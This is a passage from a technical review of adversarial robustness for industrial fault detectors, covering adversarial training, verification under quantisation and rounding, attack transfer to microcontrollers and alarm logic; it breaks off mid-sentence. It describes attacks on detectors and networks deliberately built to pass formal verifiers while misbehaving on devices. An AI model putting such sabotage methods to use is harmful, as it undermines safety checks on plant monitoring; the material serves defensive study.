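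Random noise makes the retrained network the better choice much sooner. At ε = 0.06, noise alone reduces the unprotected network to 0.55, while the retrained one stays at 0.77. A detector trained on a simulator and installed on a plant with noisier sensors might therefore benefit from adversarial training even if nobody attacks it. Training on windows with added random noise would be a simpler remedy, but the benchmark does not include it.

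### Bearings, inverters and a particle accelerator

Studies of bearings confirm that adversarial training helps, but they report little about its drawbacks. Ayas, Ayas and Djouadi (2022), in *Projected Gradient Descent Adversarial Attack and Its Defense*, used PGD to reduce a bearing network's accuracy from 99.98 to 61.25 per cent and reported that adversarial training made the network more robust. *SCS-JPGD* (2025) trains a convolutional network jointly on clean and PGD-altered vibration signals from the Case Western Reserve bearings. The network's average accuracy across four operating conditions fell from more than 90 per cent to 84.6 per cent after adversarial samples were added. This loss is smaller than in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, but the network distinguishes only four classes, so it has fewer similar faults to confuse.

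*Cyber-Resilient Fault Diagnosis Methodology in Inverter-Based Resource-Dominated Microgrids with Single-Point Measurement* (2025) applies adversarial training to electrical inverters with 24 fault classes. It raises the difficulty of the attacks in stages, up to PGD with ε = 0.1, and replays earlier attacks to keep the network robust to them. It also gives extra weight to the hardest fifth of the samples. The simulated data include disturbances that an engineer could recognise, such as a 10 per cent offset or a fifth of the samples being replaced with outdated ones.

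One recent study of real sensor data found no loss of clean accuracy. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, operators rotate a bent crystal until it steers stray particles into an absorber, and a convolutional network uses readings from two radiation monitors to identify the right angle. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, trained the existing network further on PGD examples. In the table, ε is the combined limit on two disturbances, one shared by both monitors and a smaller one specific to each, as a fraction of the channel's standard deviation within the window.

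| | Clean | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.12 | ε = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.939 | 0.872 | 0.794 | 0.392 |
| After | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.862 | 0.578 |

Fink and colleagues suggest that the altered windows served as extra training data, which was scarce because experts had labelled only 1,689 examples. The gain in clean accuracy is too small to be evidence for this. The test set has 296 windows, so the rise from 0.939 to 0.943 is one more correct answer, and a true loss of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed. The gain of 18.6 points at the largest ε is about 55 windows, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

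Their choice of perturbation set may have limited the loss of accuracy. When they attacked the network's normalised input directly, ignoring how the software prepares it, the attack tool reported an accuracy of 0.095. Most of the altered inputs could not have come from any real signal, and accuracy rose to 0.767 when they checked the results against the complete software. Training a detector to withstand inputs that cannot occur would probably reduce its accuracy without providing any protection.

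None of these studies reports certified accuracy. Longuet and colleagues come closest. For each class their satellite detector recognises, they publish the share of correctly classified recordings that they could prove robust. Multiplying that share by the accuracy for the class gives its certified accuracy. For example, if the detector classified 95 per cent of a class correctly and the verifier proved 90 per cent of those recordings robust, certified accuracy for the class would be 85.5 per cent. They report these shares only for anomalies C and D and for samples of the recordings that the two networks had not assigned to those anomalies, so certified accuracy for the whole detector cannot be calculated from them.

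Fink and colleagues report that their software is harder to verify because it divides each window by its own standard deviation, and standard verifiers need special bounds for the square root and division. Detectors that standardise with fixed values from the training data, as in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, avoid this problem. A small convolutional bearing network with ReLU units would be a suitable first candidate for certified training.

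### Defences around the detector

Some developers leave the detector unchanged and add a second program to protect it. *DFDAN* (2024) describes a network for vibration signals that checks whether a window has been altered and then tries to remove the alteration. It works with an existing detector and aims to preserve the detector's accuracy on unaltered signals. This would suit a company that bought its detector as compiled code, but the extra network takes memory and time, and a bearing sensor with 8 kiB of working memory has little of either to spare. The approach also carries a risk specific to fault detection, because a weak fault is itself a small departure from the normal signal, and a program that removes small departures could remove the fault too. A test of such a program should count how many early faults it removes.

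*DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) uses two estimators of remaining useful life for simulated turbofan engines, one ordinary and one adversarially retrained. A novelty detector compares each new window with the training data and sends unusual windows to the retrained estimator and the rest to the ordinary one, so accuracy on clean data should hardly fall. With ε = 0.1, this reduced the error by up to 64.6 per cent compared with the ordinary estimator alone and up to 52 per cent compared with the retrained one alone.

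A false alarm from the novelty detector does little harm, because it only sends a clean window to the less accurate estimator. A missed attack is worse, because the altered window then reaches the estimator with no protection. Gungor and colleagues computed their attacks on the estimators and did not also try to deceive the novelty detector. An informed attacker would look for changes that distort the estimate while keeping the window close to the training data. The reported gains therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the novelty detector.

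In *RES-HD*, Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2022) also tried a different kind of classifier, based on hyperdimensional computing. It multiplies each window by a large random matrix to produce a list of 10,000 numbers. Training adds up the lists for each class, and the classifier assigns a new window to the class whose total points in the direction most similar to that of the window's list. On the Case Western Reserve bearing data, it trained up to 25 times as fast as the neural networks.

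The study's robustness score is accuracy before the attack divided by accuracy after it, so 1 is ideal. The hyperdimensional classifier averaged 1.24 and 1.30 on data from two sensors, while the best neural network averaged 1.42 on both. The ratio doesn't measure accuracy itself, so a detector that always output "normal" would score 1.

The attacks also favoured the new classifier. Gungor and colleagues computed all of them on one convolutional substitute, and the networks that contain a copy of the substitute's design scored worst, with ratios between 2.30 and 2.77. The scores may measure little more than how much each model differs from the substitute. The hyperdimensional classifier's robustness will remain unknown until someone runs PGD on it directly, which an attacker with access could do because the classifier is built from sines, cosines and sums, all of which have gradients.

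It is also less suited to small chips than its training speed suggests. For a window of 100 readings, the random matrix has a million entries, which take up 4 megabytes as 32-bit numbers unless the chip regenerates them as needed. Multiplying by this matrix takes about ten times as many operations as running the most accurate bearing network of Garavagno and colleagues.

### The dispute over whether the cost is inherent

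Researchers disagree about whether robustness must reduce accuracy. As *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) recounts, Tsipras and colleagues showed that the two conflict under certain distributions of data. Ilyas and colleagues traced the conflict to features that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. *FrameShield* (2025), which trains a detector of unusual events in video, goes further than this theory supports by calling the trade-off intrinsic to robust optimisation in general.

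A made-up fault detector shows how robustness can reduce accuracy. One of its readings is either +1, indicating a fault, or −1, indicating a healthy machine, and is right 90 per cent of the time. Another 100 readings each average +0.3 on a faulty machine and −0.3 on a healthy one, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The mean of those 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign gives the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time. But if an attacker can shift every reading by 0.6, the mean on a faulty machine drops to about −0.3, and a detector that uses it is nearly always wrong. A robust detector has to rely on the first reading, whose sign a shift of 0.6 cannot change, and is therefore right only 90 per cent of the time.

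In the same example, if each sensor is wrong by 0.6 in a random direction, most of the errors cancel out in the mean, and the ordinary detector is still right about 99.5 per cent of the time. The robust detector gives up ten points of accuracy to guard against errors that all point the same way. An engineer should accept that loss only if a shared power supply, a common drift or an intruder could produce such errors.

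*VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were substantially less accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the robust models reached between 50 and 84 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 93.58 per cent for the reference model. Training against stronger attacks can also lower clean accuracy while adding very little robustness. In a comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), a larger training ε lowered one method's clean accuracy from 82.09 to 77.57 per cent and raised its accuracy under a strong set of attacks by only 0.19 percentage points.

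Even a persistent loss of accuracy may be avoidable. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* also lists methods that reduce the loss, including training on additional unlabelled data. If more data improve both clean accuracy and robustness, part of the loss must come from having too little data. The tuning results of Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos also suggest that the loss can be reduced. Other remedies only trade one measure for the other. TRADES adds a separate penalty for outputs that change under attack, and when *FrameShield* tried it, clean accuracy rose slightly and robustness dropped noticeably.

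Whether adversarial training keeps a fault detector accurate depends largely on how far apart the healthy and faulty windows are. If every healthy window differs from every faulty one by more than 2ε in at least one reading, their perturbation sets never overlap, and a detector that is both accurate and robust exists in principle. Better data, a larger network or more careful training might then produce it. If a healthy and a faulty window differ by less than 2ε in every reading, any detector must misclassify a perturbed version of at least one of them, as happened in the toy example at ε = 0.6.

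Many faults grow gradually from zero, so some overlap between healthy and faulty readings is certain. Suppose a leak shifts one temperature reading by 0.01 standard deviations per time step, the other channels stay the same, and ε is 0.25. For the first 50 steps, the shift is at most 0.5, so sensor errors within ε can give the leaking machine and a healthy one the same readings. A detector that never raises a false alarm within ε can therefore be made to miss the leak during those steps. Some of the accuracy lost on the Tennessee Eastman runs, which also drift gradually from normal to faulty, may come from such delays. Measuring how many steps each detector takes to report a fault would distinguish late alarms from missed faults.

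## Whether a proof survives quantisation and compilation

A verifier proves that the margin stays positive for a function on real numbers, with weights and sums of unlimited precision. The device runs a program that only approximates this function. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-valued function, from practical soundness, which concerns the outputs the device produces. A verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound, in which case a detector with a correct proof may still miss a fault.

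The function and the program can differ at every stage between the sensor and the alarm.

| Stage | What the device does |
|---|---|
| Input | rounds each reading to a code and clips readings outside its range |
| Weights | stores them as 8-bit integers or short floating-point numbers |
| Layer outputs | rounds them again and clips those that are too large |
| Sums | adds the terms in whatever order the library uses |
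| Compiler or accelerator | merges or reorders operations, or uses a faster convolution algorithm |

The first stage changes the input and the others change the function, so they need different corrections.

### Rounded inputs

Suppose a disturbance moves each reading from its recorded value xᵢ to uᵢ, with |uᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε. The device then rounds uᵢ to the nearest multiple of a step s, which moves it by at most s/2. The network receives a value vᵢ with

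|vᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε + s/2,

so the proof has to cover ε + s/2 to guarantee robustness at ε.

If 8 bits cover the range from −4 to 4 standard deviations, the 256 codes are 0.031 apart, so rounding can shift an input by up to about 0.016. That is slightly more than the ε of 0.015 at which a one-step attack cut the plain Tennessee Eastman network's accuracy to 0.60. To guarantee robustness at 0.015 after rounding, a proof would have to cover perturbations of up to 0.031, about twice as large. For the thermometer with ε = 0.25, the same rounding adds only 6 per cent to the perturbation the proof must cover. With 12 bits, the maximum rounding error falls to about 0.001.

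The correction is sometimes unnecessary. If the recorded window already consists of 8-bit codes and ε is a whole number of steps, rounding cannot carry a reading past the code at xᵢ + ε. An ε of 0.25, for example, is exactly eight steps. The correction is also unnecessary if ε already includes the converter's rounding, although a second rounding, from a 12-bit converter to an 8-bit network input, must still be added.

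Clipping can cause much larger errors, such as turning a reading of 6 into about 4. If the recorded reading lies inside the range, clipping can only move the disturbed reading closer to it, so the formula still holds. If the recorded reading lies outside the range, the verifier must start from the clipped window. This case matters for fault detectors because the sharp impacts of a damaged bearing may produce readings far outside a range chosen from healthy recordings.

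### Rounded arithmetic

Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, write the quantised form of a value v as

q = clamp( round(v/s) + z ),

where s is the step, z is an offset (often zero), and the clamp keeps q within the available integers. The value that q stands for is s(q − z). In their 8-bit format the step is 1/64, so a weight of 0.1 becomes 6 steps, or 0.094. A weight of 2.5 saturates at 1.98, the largest value available.

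The effect on a score depends on how the errors combine. For example, a unit might read 1,664 standardised values, with an error of up to 1/128 in each weight. If the errors have random signs, they typically change the unit's sum by about 0.18. If every error had the same sign as the value it multiplies, the change would be about 10. Tests on recorded windows will nearly always show a change close to 0.18, but a proof has to rule out the change of about 10.

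Saturation between layers can hide a severe fault. Suppose a detector raises the alarm when its margin, a − b − 1, is positive, where a and b are two ReLU outputs. A strong fault gives a = 6 and b = 4.5, so the margin is 0.5. In the 8-bit format both outputs saturate at 3.98, their difference disappears, and the margin becomes −1. A weaker fault with a = 3 and b = 1.5 would still raise the alarm.

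Let δ be the largest difference between any class score on the device and the corresponding real-valued score, over the whole perturbation set. The device may understate the correct class's score by δ and overstate a wrong one's by δ, so

margin on the device ≥ real-valued margin − 2δ.

The proved margin must therefore exceed 2δ. At the toy detector's faulty reading with ε = 0.3, the proved margin is 0.4, so the detector tolerates any δ below 0.2. If 8-bit inputs also require the proof to cover 0.316 instead of 0.3, the margin falls to 0.37 and the limit on δ falls to 0.18. The toy detector could tolerate a δ twice as large, because its score for "normal" is the constant 1, which a chip can store exactly.

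### Computing δ

Running both versions on test windows and recording the largest difference gives only a lower bound on δ. Debbas and colleagues compute an upper bound using zonotopes, which are star sets whose only constraint is a separate limit on each pattern. They pass one zonotope through the real-valued network and another through the quantised one, then subtract the results. Each rounding that could go up or down adds a new pattern of size one half, in integer units. A more precise version of the method adds linear constraints.

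The tests used ten networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. These networks have only five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. The table compares the method with the symbolic mode of QEBVerif, an earlier tool. It gives the average width, over 6-, 8- and 10-bit versions, of the interval that must contain the difference in a score.

| ε | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif, symbolic mode |
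|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.023 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.051 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 0.102 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The interval's width is at most 2δ, so the proved margin would have to be more than roughly 5 at ε = 0.023 and more than 400 at ε = 0.102. Very little of the required margin is due to quantisation itself. At ε = 0.074, the zonotope bounds for 6, 8 and 10 bits differ by less than 0.3 per cent, although a 6-bit step is 16 times as large as a 10-bit one.

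Most of the width comes from bounding the two networks separately. If both networks were exact copies of the toy detector, m would range from 0.4 to 1.6 in each at ε = 0.3, and subtracting the two ranges would allow a difference of 1.2 where the true difference is zero. Debbas and colleagues tried letting the two networks share their input variables, but the average width hardly changed. Much of the excess width therefore probably comes from the ReLUs, which the method still approximates separately in each network. The calculation takes under a second, so it is worth trying when ε is small, but it is unlikely to give a useful δ at the ε of an ordinary thermometer.

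### Verifying the integer network directly

A verifier that works directly on the quantised network needs no δ. Debbas and colleagues list exact methods of this kind from 2021 to 2024 that use integer programming or satisfiability solvers. These methods are sound and complete, but they take a lot of computation and scale poorly to larger networks.

The encoding shows one reason. For a rounded layer output y with input a, the solver needs an integer variable and the constraints

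a − ½ ≤ y ≤ a + ½,

plus the clamp. Unlike a ReLU in a real-valued network, the unit needs this variable even when the sign of its input is known, unless its whole range rounds to a single integer. A network with few unstable ReLUs, which would be easy for an ordinary verifier, can therefore become hard after quantisation.

Integer arithmetic removes the problem of summation order. The product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit register can hold the sum of more than 130,000 of them without overflowing. Within that limit, the sum is exact in any order. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to achieve practical soundness, because its rounding error has a known bound. The bound must match the library's rounding method, though. Code that drops the lowest bits can be wrong by almost a full step, about twice the maximum error of rounding to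 the nearest integer.

Because 8-bit inputs take finitely many values, an engineer can sometimes test all of them. At ε = 0.3, the toy detector can receive 21 codes for each reading, or 441 inputs, and running them all on the device is a complete proof for that device. The same approach works for a constant offset on one sensor in a Tennessee Eastman window. As the offset grows from −0.25 to 0.25, each of the 32 readings changes its code about 16 times, so the detector receives about 500 different windows. Covering all 52 sensors takes about 27,000 runs per recorded window, or under five hours at 625 milliseconds per run. A workstation program that reproduces the integer arithmetic exactly would take far less time.

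This requires recordings with a finer resolution than the 8-bit step, so that the engineer knows where each reading changes its code. It also fails once all the readings can vary independently, because with 17 codes for each of 1,664 readings, the number of possible windows has more than 2,000 digits.

### When the order of addition changes the answer

Some embedded detectors keep floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when the device adds from left to right, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. If the order is 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, both give 1.

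Szász and colleagues used such sums to build networks that behave differently on different devices. They started with an existing digit classifier, trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They added a unit whose weights form such a sum, connected so that one result has no effect on the classifier and the other makes it give wrong answers. One version was 98.11 per cent accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version responded to the order of addition, which depends on the software library, the processor and the number of images processed at once. The table gives its accuracy.

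| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 test images. Every configuration missed the network that reacts to precision and the hardest of the three that react to order. All ten caught the easiest, for which the ordinary left-to-right calculation already produces wide enough bounds. The hardest never misbehaved in any of the eight environments tested, but they argue that a verifier should still catch it, since few users can list every order their software might use.

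Attacks on verified networks go back at least to 2021. Szász and colleagues recount that Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors inside the verifiers' own solvers, while Jia and Rinard exploited a difference in precision between the verifier and the deployed network. Better arithmetic in the verifier can stop the first kind of attack but not the newer one, because even if the verifier calculates the real-valued output exactly, the device computes a different function.

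The same paper also proves that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of addition as the device. This is more encouraging for small devices because a microcontroller running one thread of fixed code always adds in the same order, whereas the order may vary between runs on a graphics processor. The microcontroller's developer can look up that order, give it to the verifier, and repeat the proof whenever the compiler or library changes.

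### Networks that nobody sabotaged

The inserted units mainly threaten a company that buys a detector and verifies the weights it receives. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measured the effect of rounding in ordinary networks too, by searching for false certificates from a formally verified program that computes Lipschitz bounds in exact arithmetic. For three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, the search found false certificates only at Euclidean radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In 16-bit arithmetic the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009, which is no longer negligible for a sensor. A search around the certified test images, at the radii the classifiers were designed for, found no false certificates in 32-bit arithmetic.

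Murray then added a constant of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But near a million, 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the rounding errors become large compared with the scores. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found an altered image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two classifiers gave 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of those issued.

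A developer could unintentionally create a milder version of this problem by feeding a network raw pressures in pascals, with values around 100,000, and letting the first layer subtract the average. Standardising the readings before they enter the network avoids the problem.

Murray's remedy resembles the 2δ correction. A Lipschitz constant cannot account for rounding, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. His program therefore keeps the real-valued constant and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the perturbation set. It certifies an input only if the margin exceeds the two effects combined. This takes milliseconds per input and rejects every certificate that his searches had refuted. It reduces certified accuracy only slightly, except on the CIFAR-10 photographs. For 32-bit detectors, then, δ is usually small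 and easy to bound, unlike in the 8-bit results above.

### Verifying the program as C code

Another approach is to give the detector's source code to a software verifier, a tool that checks C programs for errors. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested whether such tools work on neural networks. They wrote 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program has a property to check, which is true in 450 cases and false in 462. They established the correct answers in advance by designing the program to have a known answer, by trying every 32-bit input, or from known results and counterexamples. They then gave each of eight verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program.

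| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly reported a violation | Wrongly reported safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the tools answered 11 per cent of the problems correctly and 3 per cent wrongly, and reached no verdict on the rest. As with the neural network verifiers, false proofs are the most worrying errors, and PeSCo produced ten.

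Network size is the main obstacle. ESBMC, the most successful of the tools that gave no wrong answers, solved only 10 of 18 problems on networks with two hidden layers of four units each. On control networks with layers of 64 to 256 units, CBMC solved 80 of 296 problems and the other seven tools solved none. These tools might be able to verify the satellite reaction-wheel detector, which has 20 ReLU units, but probably not a convolutional bearing detector.

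The benchmark also shows how floating-point code can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), always increases with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. A requirement that a remaining-life estimate never move in the wrong direction, like the one for the aircraft bearings, should therefore allow a small tolerance. The exact results of functions such as tanh also depend on the mathematical library, a problem that ReLU avoids.

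Such differences seldom changed a verdict. Manino and colleagues converted problems from the neural network verifiers' competition to C and replayed the known counterexamples. For 206 of the 208 refuted properties, at least one counterexample still worked. This agrees with Murray's finding that 32-bit rounding rarely matters in ordinary networks, but it is not evidence about 8-bit code, where the errors are much larger.

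### Whether adversarial examples carry over to the device

Developers usually run attacks on the full-precision model, because rounding leaves the quantised one without useful gradients. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* compared how attacks transfer between full-precision and quantised models in 2019. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, measured this transfer for microcontrollers. They trained three image classifiers, converted them to 16-bit and 8-bit versions in the format of TensorFlow Lite Micro, a common library for small chips, and ran the experiments on an STM32 board.

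The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on adversarial examples computed for the 32-bit version of the CIFAR-10 classifier. On clean images, the three versions were between 87.5 and 88.3 per cent accurate. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including two forms of PGD.

| Attack on the 32-bit version | Average Euclidean length | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 6.6 | 46.1 | 78.4 |
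| Carlini–Wagner, Euclidean | 0.08 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 75.7 |
| AutoAttack | 0.17 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner, largest change | 0.26 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 5.6 |

Adversarial examples transfer poorly to quantised networks only in the first two rows, although Costa and Pinto state this as a general conclusion. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary. If rounding the weights shifts the boundary slightly, about half of its examples should end up on the correct side again, which is close to the 16-bit result. The 8-bit version also rounds the image. A change of length 0.08 spread over 3,072 values is about 0.0014 per value, less than the half-step of 0.002 between pixel codes, so rounding removes many of the changes. The attacks in the last two rows make changes two to three times as long, and nearly all of their examples still work.

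Direct attacks on the 8-bit version make it look more robust than it is. When Costa and Pinto ran Square Attack, which uses a model's scores but not its gradients, directly on the 8-bit version, accuracy was 82.3 per cent. When they ran the same attack on the 32-bit version and tested the resulting inputs on the 8-bit version, accuracy fell to 29.9 per cent. This gap is a sign of gradient masking. In their gradient estimates, 88 per cent of the entries were zero for the 8-bit version, compared with 70 per cent for the 32-bit version.

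### Whether quantisation helps or harms

Costa and Pinto also argue that quantisation moves inputs farther from the decision boundary. They cite Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class and needed perturbations with an average length of 1.38 to fool the 8-bit version, compared with 0.19 for the 32-bit one. But the length an attack needs is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. AutoAttack's transferred examples fooled the 8-bit version on about nine images in ten with an average length of 0.17, so the true distance must usually be far below 1.38. Boundary Attack probably searched badly on the 8-bit version.

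A later experiment supports this reading. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, queried a quantised classifier with 50,000 images, trained a substitute on its answers, and ran PGD on the substitute. The resulting images reduced the 8-bit version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.3 to 38.0 per cent, and the same procedure reduced the full-precision version's from 84.8 to 40.2 per cent. On a second task, recognising whether a person is present, the two versions ended at 75.7 and 74.4 per cent. With 1,000 test images, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

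In these figures, Huckelberry and colleagues' attack works equally well on both versions, although they describe it as specific to quantised hardware. It looks specific only because the older attacks in their comparison do much worse on the 8-bit version. The attack is quick to run, taking between half an hour and 3.4 hours of queries depending on the board.

There is also some evidence that quantisation makes networks less robust. Rounding can enlarge a change that it doesn't remove, because a change of slightly more than half a step becomes a full step. Costa and Pinto found that as the changes grew, the 8-bit version's accuracy under PGD stayed level and then dropped suddenly. In one test on images of coffee plants, a direct attack left the 32-bit version with 92 per cent accuracy and the 16-bit version with 80 per cent. Overall, these results give no good reason to expect quantisation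 to make a network much more or much less robust to a strong attack.

All of these experiments used images, and the protection against very small changes probably won't extend to disturbances of an analogue sensor. A clean pixel already has one of the 256 codes, so a change of less than half a step rounds back to the original. A voltage can lie anywhere between two codes. If a disturbance shifts it by 0.001 standard deviations and the codes are 0.031 apart, the shift changes the code about 3 per cent of the time, and then by a full step. In a window of 1,664 readings, about 53 would change. Rounding therefore leaves the average change at 0.001 standard deviations.

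Adversarial training seems to survive quantisation. Costa and Pinto retrained their classifiers with PGD examples before converting them, and the 8-bit versions stayed within half a percentage point of the 32-bit ones on clean images. Every defence that kept the loss of accuracy under attack below 20 points in the 32-bit version also did so after conversion, but some defences appeared to work only on the 8-bit version. An engineer should therefore choose a defence by attacking the full-precision model, then replay the successful examples on the device, including some that go well past the decision boundary.

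## Whether the alarm stays stable over time on the device

The proofs and attacks described so far concern one window at a time, but the alarm an operator responds to depends on a long series of outputs. A detector that is right on 99 per cent of windows can still switch its alarm on and off many times an hour. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, reports that in the last ten minutes before the 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms and failed to recognise a stuck valve.

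A fault detector responds stably if it meets these requirements under every disturbance within ε:

- while the machine's condition stays the same, the output does not flicker between classes;
- after a fault begins, the alarm comes within a fixed time;
- the device finishes processing each window before the next one is due.

The requirements have to hold together. A detector that always outputs "normal" never flickers.

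### Hysteresis, counters and voting

Engineers usually put simple logic between the detector and the alarm. Hysteresis, which alarm engineers call a deadband, raises the alarm at one threshold and clears it at a lower one. Suppose the highest fault score leads the score for "normal" by 0.6, 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.1 in five successive windows. With a single threshold at zero, the alarm goes on, off, on and off. If the logic raises the alarm at 0.5 and clears it at −0.5, the alarm goes on in the first window and stays on. The OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime*, part of an industrial standard, also describes an off-delay, which keeps the alarm on when the value drops below the limit only briefly.

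Lowering the clearing threshold does not delay a new alarm, but lowering it too far makes the alarm useless. In one of Adnan's examples, widening the deadband from 1 to 4 units cut the average detection delay from 0.65 to 0.08 samples. However, his formulas also imply that the alarm would be on more than 90 per cent of the time on a healthy machine, so it would usually be on already when a fault began.

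A persistence counter raises the alarm only after n consecutive windows indicate a fault. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) uses such a counter on the output of a learned model that predicts unwanted outcomes in business processes, and chooses the counter's length and the model's threshold together. If a detector flags each faulty window with probability q, independently of the others, the counter needs an average of

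(1 − qⁿ) / ((1 − q)qⁿ)

windows. With q = 0.9 and n = 3, that is 3.7 windows, so the alarm comes 2.7 steps after the first faulty window. The delay exceeds two steps because a single miss resets the count.

Voting is less strict, because it requires only some of the last few windows to agree. With the same q, a rule that needs two of the last three windows takes 1.2 steps on average. Adnan traces such rules to quality-control tests that Western Electric proposed in 1956. Averaging the readings has a similar effect. In another of Adnan's examples, averaging eight readings instead of two lowered the rates of false and missed alarms from 7.9 to 0.3 per cent but raised the average delay from 1.33 to 3.1 seconds.

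In *Design and Analysis of Improved Alarm Delay-Timers*, Zang, Yang and Huang (2015) simulated a counter of three on a single noisy signal, which cut false alarms from 15.9 to 2.7 per cent. They report that the average delay rose from 0.207 to only 1.113 steps. This is hard to believe, because the third faulty reading arrives two steps after the first, and Adnan's formula gives about 3.0 steps for the same signal. They also propose skipping the count when a reading is too extreme for normal operation. A learned detector could do the same when a fault's score leads by a wide margin. This would speed up the response to severe faults, but a single badly disturbed window could raise a false alarm.

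### Why overlapping windows err together

How much counting helps depends on how the errors are related. The table assumes that each healthy window has a 0.1 probability of a false alarm. The delays again assume that the detector flags each faulty window independently with probability 0.9.

| Rule | False alarm, independent errors | False alarm, fully shared errors | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
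| One window | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 steps |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.1 | 1.2 steps |
| Three in a row | 0.001 | 0.1 | 2.7 steps |

Adnan's formulas assume independent samples, but overlapping windows are far from independent. If one disturbed reading causes a false alarm in all 32 Tennessee Eastman windows that contain it, a counter of three gives no protection, and the probability of three false alarms in a row approaches 0.1 instead of 0.001.

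A counter of 33 would help, because at least one of those windows would not contain the bad reading, but it would delay every real alarm by at least 32 steps. Counting only windows that don't overlap is no faster, since the first and third windows end 64 steps apart. Neither remedy works against a constant offset, because it affects every window.

A slow chip avoids part of this problem. The most accurate bearing network of Garavagno and colleagues takes 625 milliseconds to process a 43-millisecond window, so successive windows share no readings and a brief voltage spike can corrupt only one of them. A counter of three then delays the alarm by two more inferences, or 1.25 seconds.

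*Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) measures the effect of repeated testing in a simulated system. Its monitor checks 20 connections in 151 overlapping windows. A single healthy test would exceed the threshold about 1 per cent of the time, but 90 per cent of healthy runs raised a false alarm. A higher threshold and a longer counter reduced that to 10 per cent, but the monitor then missed 18 of 40 real changes. *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) describes a similar trade-off. When successive values are positively correlated, adjusting the test to reduce false alarms makes detection much slower.

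False alarms also cluster outside simulations. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* lists 304 false alarms in 57 hours of one volunteer's recordings. Merging alarms within 30 minutes of each other into one event would have left 20. Merging saves the operator work, but it doesn't make the first false alarm less likely. On a machine, the logic would also have to still report a new type of fault during those 30 minutes.

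Short delays can remove many brief alarms. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), a review, cites a year of trauma care with 316,688 alarms. A 2-second delay would have removed 25 per cent of them, and a 5-second delay 49 per cent. Because about half would have remained even with the longer delay, an engineer should decide how long a counter delays the alarm by using runs of errors recorded on the machine itself.

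### Verifying several windows together

A disturbance at the sensor changes each reading only once, so windows that share a reading also share the change. Fink and colleagues applied this restriction when they attacked their classifier at CERN. They optimised a single disturbance over 16 successive windows of one recording, and it changed the output from the correct class to a wrong one throughout. The class probabilities moved smoothly from window to window, so a check for flicker would probably have missed the attack.

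A verifier should apply the same restriction. Three successive 32-step windows cover 34 time steps, so with 52 channels they contain

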